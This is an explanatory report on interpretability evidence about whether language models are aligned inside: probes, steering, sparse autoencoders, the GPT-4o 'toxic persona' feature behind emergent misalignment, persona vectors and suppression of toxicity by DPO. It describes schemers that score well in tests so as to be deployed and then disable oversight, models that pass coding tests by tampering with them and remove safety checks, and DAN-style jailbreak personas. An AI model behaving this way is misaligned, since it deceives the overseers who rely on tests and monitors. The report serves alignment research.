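# Does aligned behavior in language models reflect aligned internal processing? The interpretability evidence

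## The question and the methods for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to continue a very large body of mostly human writing, so that it follows "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Post-training then uses demonstrations, ratings and rewards to turn the network into an assistant. If a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant answers, whereas the pretrained network might have continued with more quiz questions.

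A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. According to the claim that models are aligned by default, ordinary training is enough to make models want what their developers intend, in whatever sense a neural network can want something. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* proposes that models learn good from bad during pretraining, and that later training on values quickly pushes them toward the good. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* supports the pretraining part of this claim with an argument about language. It argues that a promise binds the speaker, that an excuse acknowledges a standard and gives a reason for departing from it, and that a system that learns language at scale learns these relations too.

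Some people who consider alignment unsolved still believe that present models are aligned. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from inside the AI company Anthropic, rates most current models "pretty well aligned". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes this belief but gives the most exact wording of it, that AI systems are "genuinely trying to do what they're supposed to do", for instance by following their developer's written specification. "Genuinely" is the difficult word, because it concerns the cause of the behavior as well as the behavior itself.

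### Why good behavior does not settle the claim

Developers judge alignment mostly by behavior. *Alignment is not solved*, by another Anthropic researcher, calls automated auditing the best measure so far, though a very imperfect one. In these audits, one model receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. Another model then reads the exchange and grades it.

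A model can pass a behavioral audit for several different internal reasons. The forum post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* starts from the idea that training favors whatever computation produces high-scoring behavior, and it describes three kinds of motivation that could result. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something close to it such as continued influence. A schemer has a long-term goal of its own and scores well in training so that it will be deployed, where it has more room to act. A kludge is a patchwork of habits that scored well, such as flattering the user. In training, all three do whatever scores best. In deployment, the schemer may try to disable oversight, while the kludge is unlikely to carry out any strategy far from what it practiced.

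The post has limits, some of which its author concedes. It leaves out how reflection might change a model's motives, and models with different motives would behave exactly alike in training only if a single behavior scores best. But wherever the score tracks the developers' wishes, a model that really shares those wishes would also behave like the others, and nobody could identify it from its behavior alone.

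In statistics, data identify a property if only one value of that property could have produced them. Test transcripts do not identify alignment in this sense. Let θ be a complete hypothesis about how a model is disposed to act, and let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability that such a model takes action a after the history h when its input also contains a cue z associated with testing, such as a stock phrase in the instructions. Any set of tests covers a finite number of histories. Suppose two hypotheses, θ and θ′, give every action the same probability on those histories and under those cues, but different probabilities elsewhere. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of each environment reply and each model action, averaged over the cues. Every factor is the same under θ and θ′, so the products are the same too. No rule for reading transcripts can then distinguish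 the two hypotheses, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

In a toy example, an agent must cross a bridge over lava, and blue guardrails flank the bridge in every test layout. A careful agent always avoids the lava, while a guardrail-dependent agent avoids it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes the shortest path, even if that path goes through lava. The two agents will behave the same way however many test crossings they make, but they may behave differently at the first bridge without guardrails.

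The argument assumes that θ′ is possible but does not show that it is likely. Training might make models like θ′ very rare, which is roughly what believers in default alignment think. But the argument does show that evidence for this rarity must come from somewhere other than the test transcripts.

There is also a limit on how differently a model can behave in testing and in deployment. Suppose a situation is equally likely to come from either, and let I be the information, in nats, that the model's input carries about which one it came from. Then the distance V between the model's distributions of actions in testing and in deployment (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap) satisfies V ≤ √(2I). A model that has no way to tell a test from real use must therefore act the same way in both, which is why researchers are interested in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated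 or not, that it is being tested. The bound gives little reassurance if the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight, are hard to fake.

### Two questions about the inside

Models that behave identically in tests can still differ in the computation that produces the behavior, so looking inside a model supplies evidence that transcripts lack. But "Is it aligned inside?" is too vague to test, and it combines two questions that need different evidence.

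1. Does the model's internal state agree with what it says? A model that tells a student a wrong sum is right, while its internal numbers mark the sum as wrong, fails here.
2. Does the model hold an aim other than the one it shows? A model that gives sound financial advice but quietly favors one bank's funds whenever it can has such an aim.

The two questions can have different answers. A model may say something false only to please the user. A model with a hidden objective, meaning an undisclosed aim that shapes its behavior, may make no false statements in a long conversation. A disagreement between a model's internal state and what it says can show up in one sentence, whereas an aim shows up only across many situations. Both questions apply to each of the ten cases that follow, and a clear answer to one often leaves the other open.

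### Activations and linear probes

A model processes text in layers. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The numbers in this vector at a given layer are the token's activations at that layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined models from Google's Gemma 3 family. The largest has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token at each layer, so a single token produces about 333,000 numbers. At the last token of "The Eiffel Tower stands in", those numbers contain the information the model needs to write "Paris".

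It matters which token a researcher reads. Kumar reads the model's internal state at the last token of the finished response, after the model has given an honest or deceptive answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reads it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and so captures the state from which the model will generate its answer.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property off an activation vector h:

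p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to a neutral subject, whether sentences are grammatical. To fit a probe, a researcher collects activations on labeled examples and adjusts w and b to minimize the logistic loss, leaving the language model unchanged. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), each transcript adds log(1 + e^(−ys)) to the loss, where s is the probe's score before σ is applied, and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. The loss is large when the score is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right.

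Researchers usually choose a linear probe because a more flexible classifier could learn complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the residual stream (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026). A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary already separates the two kinds of activation.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* has only 100 examples, and each activation has 8,192 numbers, so even a linear probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is anything to find. The paper therefore scores the probe only on examples it wasn't trained on, then shuffles the labels and reruns the whole procedure 200 times per layer. The probe's accuracy on the true labels has to beat its accuracy on the shuffled ones.

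A probe may also detect something real but unintended. Kumar points out that in existing benchmarks for deception probes, researchers produce the honest and deceptive examples by giving the model different instructions. A probe may then learn to recognize the instruction, or the style that comes with it.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) treats a probe's margin over chance as a lower bound on the linearly available information, so a probe that does no better than chance does not show that the information is absent.

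Probes suit the question about agreement especially well because researchers can compare a probe's reading with the model's own answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) makes this comparison cleanly. The experimenters inject one of nine sentences into the activations, a probe predicts which one, and the model picks a label from 1 to 9. If the probe is more accurate than the model, the activations hold information that the model's answer leaves out.

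Companies do not release the activations of most commercial models, so *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replays transcripts from such models through a smaller open model and probes that one. This measures how the smaller model represents deceptive text it reads, which is useful for monitoring but does not reveal the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

### Directions and steering

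A direction is a line in activation space along which some concept or trait varies. The weights w of a probe define one. A direction can also be found without fitting a probe, by subtracting the average activation over examples that lack the property from the average over examples that have it.

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses texts from testing contexts and texts from deployment contexts as the two groups, and computes a separate direction at each of the model's 80 layers. How far a new activation lies along v gives a score for how test-like the text appears. The paper also tests random directions with matching statistics and simple rules based on prompt length, since a direction is only of interest if it does better than these.

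Steering uses the direction v to change the model's output. While the model is writing, a researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, or subtracts v to suppress the trait. If v represents formality, a friendly note should come out more formal when α is positive and more casual when α is negative.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes a related intervention called activation patching. The researcher runs the model once on a clean prompt and once on a corrupted one, then copies selected activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this restores the right answer, the copied activations helped to produce it.

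### Features from sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a small network that breaks each activation vector x into many features, few of them active at once. For feature i the encoder computes an activity f_i, which is zero or positive, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

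x ≈ b + Σ f_i · d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with total feature activity, and the penalty is what keeps most features at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures.

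Researchers label an autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate each one most, and a label can be wrong. Templeton and colleagues test whether the labeled concept is present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature's activity changes the model's output to match. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active every time the concept appears. This matters for alignment because an inactive "deception" feature may mean that there is no deception or that the feature missed it. The reconstructions also account for only about 65% or more of the variation in the activations, so the features don't capture everything the model computes. Templeton and colleagues also warn against reading much into the existence of features for lying, because a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying.

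### Comparing models, tracing causes, reading in words

Some methods build on these by running the same texts through a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and comparing the activations to see what changed. If a model is fine-tuned on legal contracts, for example, one would expect its features for legal phrasing to fire more often on ordinary letters. The comparison narrows the search for hidden aims, because any aim the fine-tuning introduced should lie somewhere in the difference.

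An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's computation on a single prompt, showing which features caused which others and finally the output. For "the capital of the state that contains Dallas", the graph might run from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas and then to the word "Austin". Researchers can compare the graph with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to see whether the written steps match the computed ones.

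Other tools turn activations into sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models: one describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If a user asks a vague medical question, the description might mention that the user seems frightened, even if the reply doesn't. People can read these descriptions without any training in the method, but mistakes are hard to spot because the text is fluent.

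### Three grades of evidence

These methods support conclusions of very different strength, and much disagreement about interpretability results comes down to which grade a result reaches.

Decoding is the weakest grade of evidence. A probe or feature shows that a property can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that property.

Intervention gives stronger evidence than correlation. Researchers steer, patch or delete the internal state and observe whether behavior changes in the expected way. Sengupta and colleagues mainly distinguish between methods that yield correlations and methods that test causes. However, a strong push along a direction can force the model into states it never enters by itself, so a successful intervention shows only that the direction can drive the behavior. A further test has to show that it does so in ordinary use. A fair comparison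 includes a push of the same size in a random direction.

The default-alignment claim calls for predictive evidence, in which an internal reading correctly predicts what the model will do in settings that played no part in finding the reading. Such evidence bears directly on the identifiability problem, since two hypotheses that agree on every test differ only outside the tests. Sengupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that one behavior may have several valid mechanistic explanations, so an internal account can be as underdetermined as a behavioral one until it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong.

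Forecasts have to be checked against known answers, which are scarce for hidden aims. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and test whether a method finds it. It is uncertain how well success on these models carries over to flaws that nobody planted.

### How to score a detector

A detector such as a probe gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. AUROC measures the detector's performance without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, for example a lie, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well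 below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases backwards.

A deception detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no deception at a low false-positive rate. For example, a detector might score 1,000 honest replies and 100 deceptive ones, with 20 of the honest replies scoring above every deceptive reply and the other 980 scoring below them all. Each deceptive reply outscores 980 of the 1,000 honest ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. But if at most 1% of honest replies, or ten, can be flagged, the threshold has to sit among the 20 high-scoring honest replies, and the detector flags no deceptive replies.

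Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positive cases a detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only a fixed share of negative cases, often 1%. Even 1% can be too high where deception is rare. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, a detector with 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate finds 50 of them and also flags about 10,000 honest replies, so roughly one alarm in 200 is real. The 1% rate holds only for text similar to what the researchers used to set the threshold. On a new kind of conversation, the same threshold may flag far more, or almost nothing.

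## The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Testing an internal detector requires models that clearly misbehave, and in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an easy way to make them. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

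The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and fine-tuning on it produced little broad misalignment. So the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The two datasets differ mainly in the kind of assistant that would write such answers, one who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's program or one who helps a teacher.

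Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that difference inside GPT-4o, whose activations they could access as OpenAI staff. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

### Bad advice in eight fields

Wang and colleagues first checked that the effect was not limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science), each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For one user who reported nosebleeds after using a sauna, the correct answer suggests a saline spray and seeing a doctor if the bleeding recurs. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand, which would thin the blood.

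Wang and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model 44 open-ended questions. A second model graded every answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and the misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. Wanting money or power doesn't count as misaligned if the question invited it, unless the answer endorses harmful means. They discarded refusals, garbled text, off-topic replies and satire and sampled again, so the score is higher than it would be if those answers were included.

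Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which excluded satirical answers, because models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

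Two further experiments narrowed the possible explanations. In the first, Wang and colleagues used a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were rated misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked about an ordinary problem. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became as broadly misaligned as the normal model had after the same kind of fine-tuning. This counts against the rival explanation in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety alignment. The helpful-only model had little safety training to erode, but fine-tuning still changed it from a model with a few narrow faults into a generally malicious one.

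The second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. Because a reward is a single number, it can't convey a personality through wording and tone, as a dataset of wrong answers written by another model might. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or cars. The model's misalignment score was 0% at the start and rose during training in most of these fields. It rose more in a version without safety training. The health run collapsed, and the model never learned to earn high reward. The results showed that a model can become broadly malicious without being shown examples of malice, which suggested to Wang and colleagues that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

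The chains of thought fit that idea. The original o3-mini often wrote that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on bad rewards, it sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", a "bad boy persona", or DAN ("Do Anything Now", a role from a well-known prompt for getting chatbots to drop their rules). GPT-4o doesn't write out a chain of thought, so the researchers had to look at its activations.

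### How the search found the feature

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. The activations came from the base model, the network before post-training, while it read pretraining text. They expected the representations that govern generalization to form at that stage. They then ran the 44 test questions through the assistant model before and after each fine-tuning and computed, for every feature i,

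Δ_i = (average activity of i after fine-tuning) − (average activity of i before)

They averaged Δ_i over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then numbered the features from largest average increase to smallest, so feature #10 has the tenth-largest.

To find out which features cause misbehavior, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 top-ranked features, one at a time, while it answered the questions. They used a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features remained, and #10 steered the model toward misalignment most strongly. The nine features whose activations rose more than #10's after fine-tuning had less effect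 on behavior.

When Wang and colleagues subtracted feature #10 in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that this suppressed misalignment almost completely in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice. It also reports that strong steering sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short, and calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument".

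Wang and colleagues explain why fine-tuning would raise this feature. Fine-tuning reduces a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the training answers low probability. When they steered the original GPT-4o with feature #10, its loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every correct one. A malicious character would plausibly write the incorrect answers, so turning up the feature helps the model fit them. The model could in principle learn to give bad car advice and nothing else, but Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment reaches a lower loss and withstands perturbation better than the narrow kind.

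Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four models whose weights anyone can download. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a single feature that activates on attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode raised the well-behaved model's misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice raised it to at most 35%. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the most effective feature raised the rate to only 16%, less than fine-tuning did.

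They also tested random features as a control. In three of the models, features drawn at random from the same pool of large increases produced average rates between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2% to 5% for features the researchers had chosen because their labels sounded relevant. This rules out the objection that any strong steering makes a model malicious. But the average chosen feature had little effect, and the 62% is the best result among 29 candidates in one model. Ranking features by increase again did not predict which ones would steer.

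### What the feature represents

Wang and colleagues named feature #10 after reading the texts that activated it most. In web text, these were mostly quotations from morally dubious people, such as German airmen of the Second World War laughing about the towns they had shot up, a schemer in fan fiction plotting a forced marriage, and people whose sexist remarks had won awards. In chatbot conversations, the feature was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. When they steered GPT-4o with the feature and prompted it to make one wish, its answer was unlimited control over people's lives.

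Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and "persona" implies that it represents a character and not just toxicity. They tested this claim on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Some of the jailbreaks ask the model to become a transgressive character, while others use tricks such as pretending to be interested in history. The feature's peak activity separated the character jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. It was barely active on the ordinary instructions.

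Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm and fiction: sarcastic advice, satire, jokes by invented characters, and scathing reviews. The features affect different behaviors. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with the satire feature did increase falsehoods. The fine-tuned models also differed from each other, and none had a pattern of misbehavior that matched any single feature. "The model switched to its evil persona" is therefore too simple an explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* provides similar evidence from behavior alone. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave answers that bunched near the top of the rating scale, quite unlike the more structured answers that base models gave when asked to play a toxic character.

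The search also favored features for open malice, because Wang and colleagues selected features by how much each one raised a score for it. A feature for quiet disloyalty would have had little chance of reaching the final ten.

### How well it predicts misalignment

The change in feature #10 separated all the misaligned fine-tuned models in the study from all the aligned ones. The feature's average activity on a single test question was often enough to do this. The result is strong, but the feature ranking came from nine of the misaligned models, and questions designed to provoke misbehavior separated the models better than unrelated prompts did.

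Wang and colleagues also propose using the feature as an early warning of misalignment. They trained separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the proportion that were incorrect. Misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers or 75% of code answers were bad, while the toxic persona feature rose substantially at only 5%. Because each proportion was tested on a separate model, the experiment did not show a model with a raised feature later becoming misaligned. A model trained on 5% bad data had a misalignment score of zero, so the raised feature either reflected a disposition that the 44 questions missed or was a false alarm.

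Models trained to cheat provided a better test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed their tests by tampering with them. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment on the usual questions, yet feature #10 had risen, though less than in the openly malicious models. On other tests, the model was more likely than a non-cheating version to confidently answer questions that required tools it lacked, remove safety checks that got in the way of a task, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. The rise in feature #10 was therefore a sign of a problem that the standard questions missed, though a rough one. Adding the feature to the ordinary GPT-4o made it more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but not to answer questions that required tools it lacked.

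The search was also easier than a real audit would be, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the models did wrong, had questions that elicited it, and compared models separated by a short, narrow fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three sarcasm features also made the top 100, but two of the ten key features fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor could have found some of the relevant features on that list, but would still have needed a test for the misbehavior to show that they mattered.

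It is unclear how often ordinary training data would cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human writing, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong answers to math problems. When they stopped training before the model became incoherent, misalignment stayed under 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

### Repair with a few hundred examples

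Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues had made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, and they then fine-tuned that model on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, and that remainder came from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

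After the health training, the toxic persona feature was less active but still above its original level. The model also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and on a wider set of tests some bad behaviors had not returned to normal after 180 steps. A developer who looked only at the 44 questions would have concluded that the model was fully repaired. Other experiments are needed to tell whether such training removes a persona or only suppresses it, but the leftover activity shows that a model can score almost perfectly even though its internal state has not returned to where it began.

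### The assistant features

The features above became more active after bad-advice training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined those that became less active. It used the same autoencoder and comparison, took the 1,000 features whose activity dropped most, and increased each one's activity in the misaligned models. Several restored good behavior. Many of the ten strongest related to explaining, advising or answering questions.

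Feature #-1, which had the largest drop, worked best. Turning it up brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%, while every other feature that repaired the models made them less coherent. In web text, the feature is most active on instructional, explanatory prose. In chats, it peaks at the marker that opens each assistant turn, where it is the most active feature in the autoencoder. OpenAI concluded that it represents the assistant character.

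Turning up the toxic persona feature makes the original GPT-4o malicious, but turning down the assistant features one by one mostly does not. With feature #-1 turned down, the answers became whimsical and abstract. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. The loss of the protective features partly supports the erosion account, since bad-advice training does weaken something that OpenAI's post-training relies on, but erosion is not the only effect of that training.

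### From a stored persona to the ordinary model

The steering experiments show that GPT-4o stores a representation of a malicious character and that amplifying it produces malicious answers. They don't establish that GPT-4o is really malicious and only appears polite until fine-tuning exposes it. A network that has learned to continue novels, war memoirs and internet arguments needs some such representation to predict what villains say next.

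Nadaf's experiments distinguish a model's capacity for misaligned behavior from its use of that capacity. He extracted a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Steering the model along these directions produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Without steering, the same model gave none in 400 attempts. When Nadaf blocked the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. Blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have interfered with more than the persona. All of these results come from one model.

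Two of OpenAI's findings are evidence against the idea that GPT-4o's aligned behavior is a mask over a malicious character. The toxic persona feature is barely active on ordinary instructions, where one would expect to see it if such a character were directing the model's everyday work. Turning down the assistant features also doesn't reveal a malicious character, although OpenAI tested them one at a time and at a fixed strength, and other protective features may have compensated.

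The direct test would subtract the toxic persona feature from ordinary GPT-4o and check whether its everyday behavior changes. The 44 questions would reveal little, because the ordinary model gives almost no misaligned answers to them. The test would have to measure a fault that ordinary GPT-4o does have, such as flattering users, and show that subtracting the feature reduces it.

Low activation of the toxic persona feature (#10) is evidence against only one kind of misalignment in GPT-4o. The toxic persona openly says it wants to rule people, so any reader of the transcript can recognize it. A model that behaved well only to get deployed would sound like the helpful assistant on all 44 questions, and its assistant features might well be active while it did so. The autoencoder also learned its features from the base model's activations on pretraining text, so an aim that arose during later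 training might have no feature of its own. Wang and colleagues note that longer training may call for other tools.

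## Trait directions, and whether alignment training removes or suppresses them

The toxic persona feature remained partly active in the repaired GPT-4o, which suggests that training can suppress an unwanted trait without removing it. To study this for traits in general, researchers need to find each trait's direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this for any trait they can name.

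A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to hallucinate (make up information). An automated pipeline takes the trait's name and a short description, then generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and another to correct the user's mistakes. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of responses. The original vectors came from two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the list to 53 traits, 17 of them for models that act as clinicians.

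The researchers checked each vector by steering the model with it. When they added the "evil" vector, the model started to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts.

The vectors also have some predictive value. The researchers wrote system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. When a prompt led the model to show the trait, the vector became active before the model began to answer. To forecast the effects of fine-tuning, the researchers scored real conversations by how much each would push a model along a vector, then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen ones. The high-scoring conversations produced more of the trait than the random ones, and the low-scoring ones usually produced less. This held even after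 a language model had filtered out conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining conversations would be hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high on the sycophancy vector.

This result comes close to the predictive grade of evidence, since a vector found by prompting predicted the results of training on other data. The method works only for traits that a prompt can bring out. If no instruction makes a model reveal some aim, the pipeline has no contrasting responses from which to compute a vector.

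Anthropic's researchers used the vectors to counter bad traits. Subtracting a vector after harmful fine-tuning reversed the personality change but made the model less capable. Preventative steering, which adds the harmful vector during fine-tuning, worked better and hardly lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of knowledge. Anthropic compares it to a vaccine. Training on evil data normally pushes the weights toward evil, but if steering already supplies that push, training changes the weights less, and the model stays well behaved once the steering stops.

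### Removal, suppression and bypassing

Suppose that a pretrained model swears when provoked and that alignment training makes it polite. Training could have done one of three things.

- Removal: the representation behind the swearing is gone, and the network no longer computes it.
- Suppression: the representation survives in the weights, but the prompts that used to activate it no longer do.
- Bypassing: the representation becomes as active as before, but later layers cancel or ignore it.

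A researcher can first measure the representation's activity on the provoking prompts before and after training. If the swearing has stopped but the activity is unchanged, the model is bypassing the representation. If the activity has fallen, the researcher can raise it again and see whether the swearing returns. If it does, that indicates suppression. If it doesn't, removal is more likely but unproven, because training may have moved the representation to another direction, which only a new search of the trained model would find.

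Researchers can raise activity along a trait direction by adding a vector from outside. This tests whether the later layers still respond to that direction, but not whether the model can still produce the vector itself. Reactivating the model's own dormant weights tests both. For personas, researchers also have to measure activity while the model writes its own replies, since activity while it reads about a villain is normal.

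### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made both measurements on GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. Each of its layers contains a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines when it fires, and a value vector v_i, which it adds to the residual stream x when it does:

output = Σ m_i · v_i, where m_i = g(x · k_i)

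The function g is close to zero when x · k_i is negative. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognized toxic internet comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output.

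They then trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alignment method that uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the model's probability for the preferred text divided by the original model's probability for it. N is the same ratio for the rejected text, and β is a constant. The loss falls as P rises relative to N. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208.

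The weights barely changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 would mean an identical direction). But the toxic neurons fired much less on the same prompts. Tiny changes across many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the residual stream, which moved x away from the regions where x · k_i is positive. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, so they responded more strongly to the same text. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model's general fluency did not change.

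Lee and colleagues say that training "bypassed" the toxic capability, because the residual stream goes around the regions that trigger it. In this report's terms, the result is suppression, since the neurons became inactive and the model's own dormant weights brought the behavior back. Lee and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the training method, because alignment losses usually include a term that penalizes large departures from the original model. They contrast their result with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks added "wrappers" in a model's late layers, and these sound more like bypassing.

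GPT-2 medium has no assistant character, and the toxicity in this experiment is mostly crude language. A disposition to deceive users may not be concentrated in a handful of neurons. Studies of larger models provide some of the same kind of evidence, but they rarely include the full comparison before and after alignment training.

### Where persona directions come from

If alignment training suppresses a trait, the trait must have been there beforehand. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues in which trait directions appeared early in pretraining and could still steer the model after post-training. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The direction was already readable in the base model, with an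 AUROC of about 0.89, while shuffled labels gave chance results.

Neither finding proves that the direction came from human writing. Modern pretraining data may include text written by other AI assistants, so Drake and Eberstadt claim only that the direction existed before post-training. Nadaf also leaves open whether pretraining or post-training installed the persona directions he found in a related model.

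To find what kind of text might produce such features, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their four models and ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features that cause misbehavior. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and mocking opinion posts. The web documents are a stand-in for the models' real training data, which the developers haven't published, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

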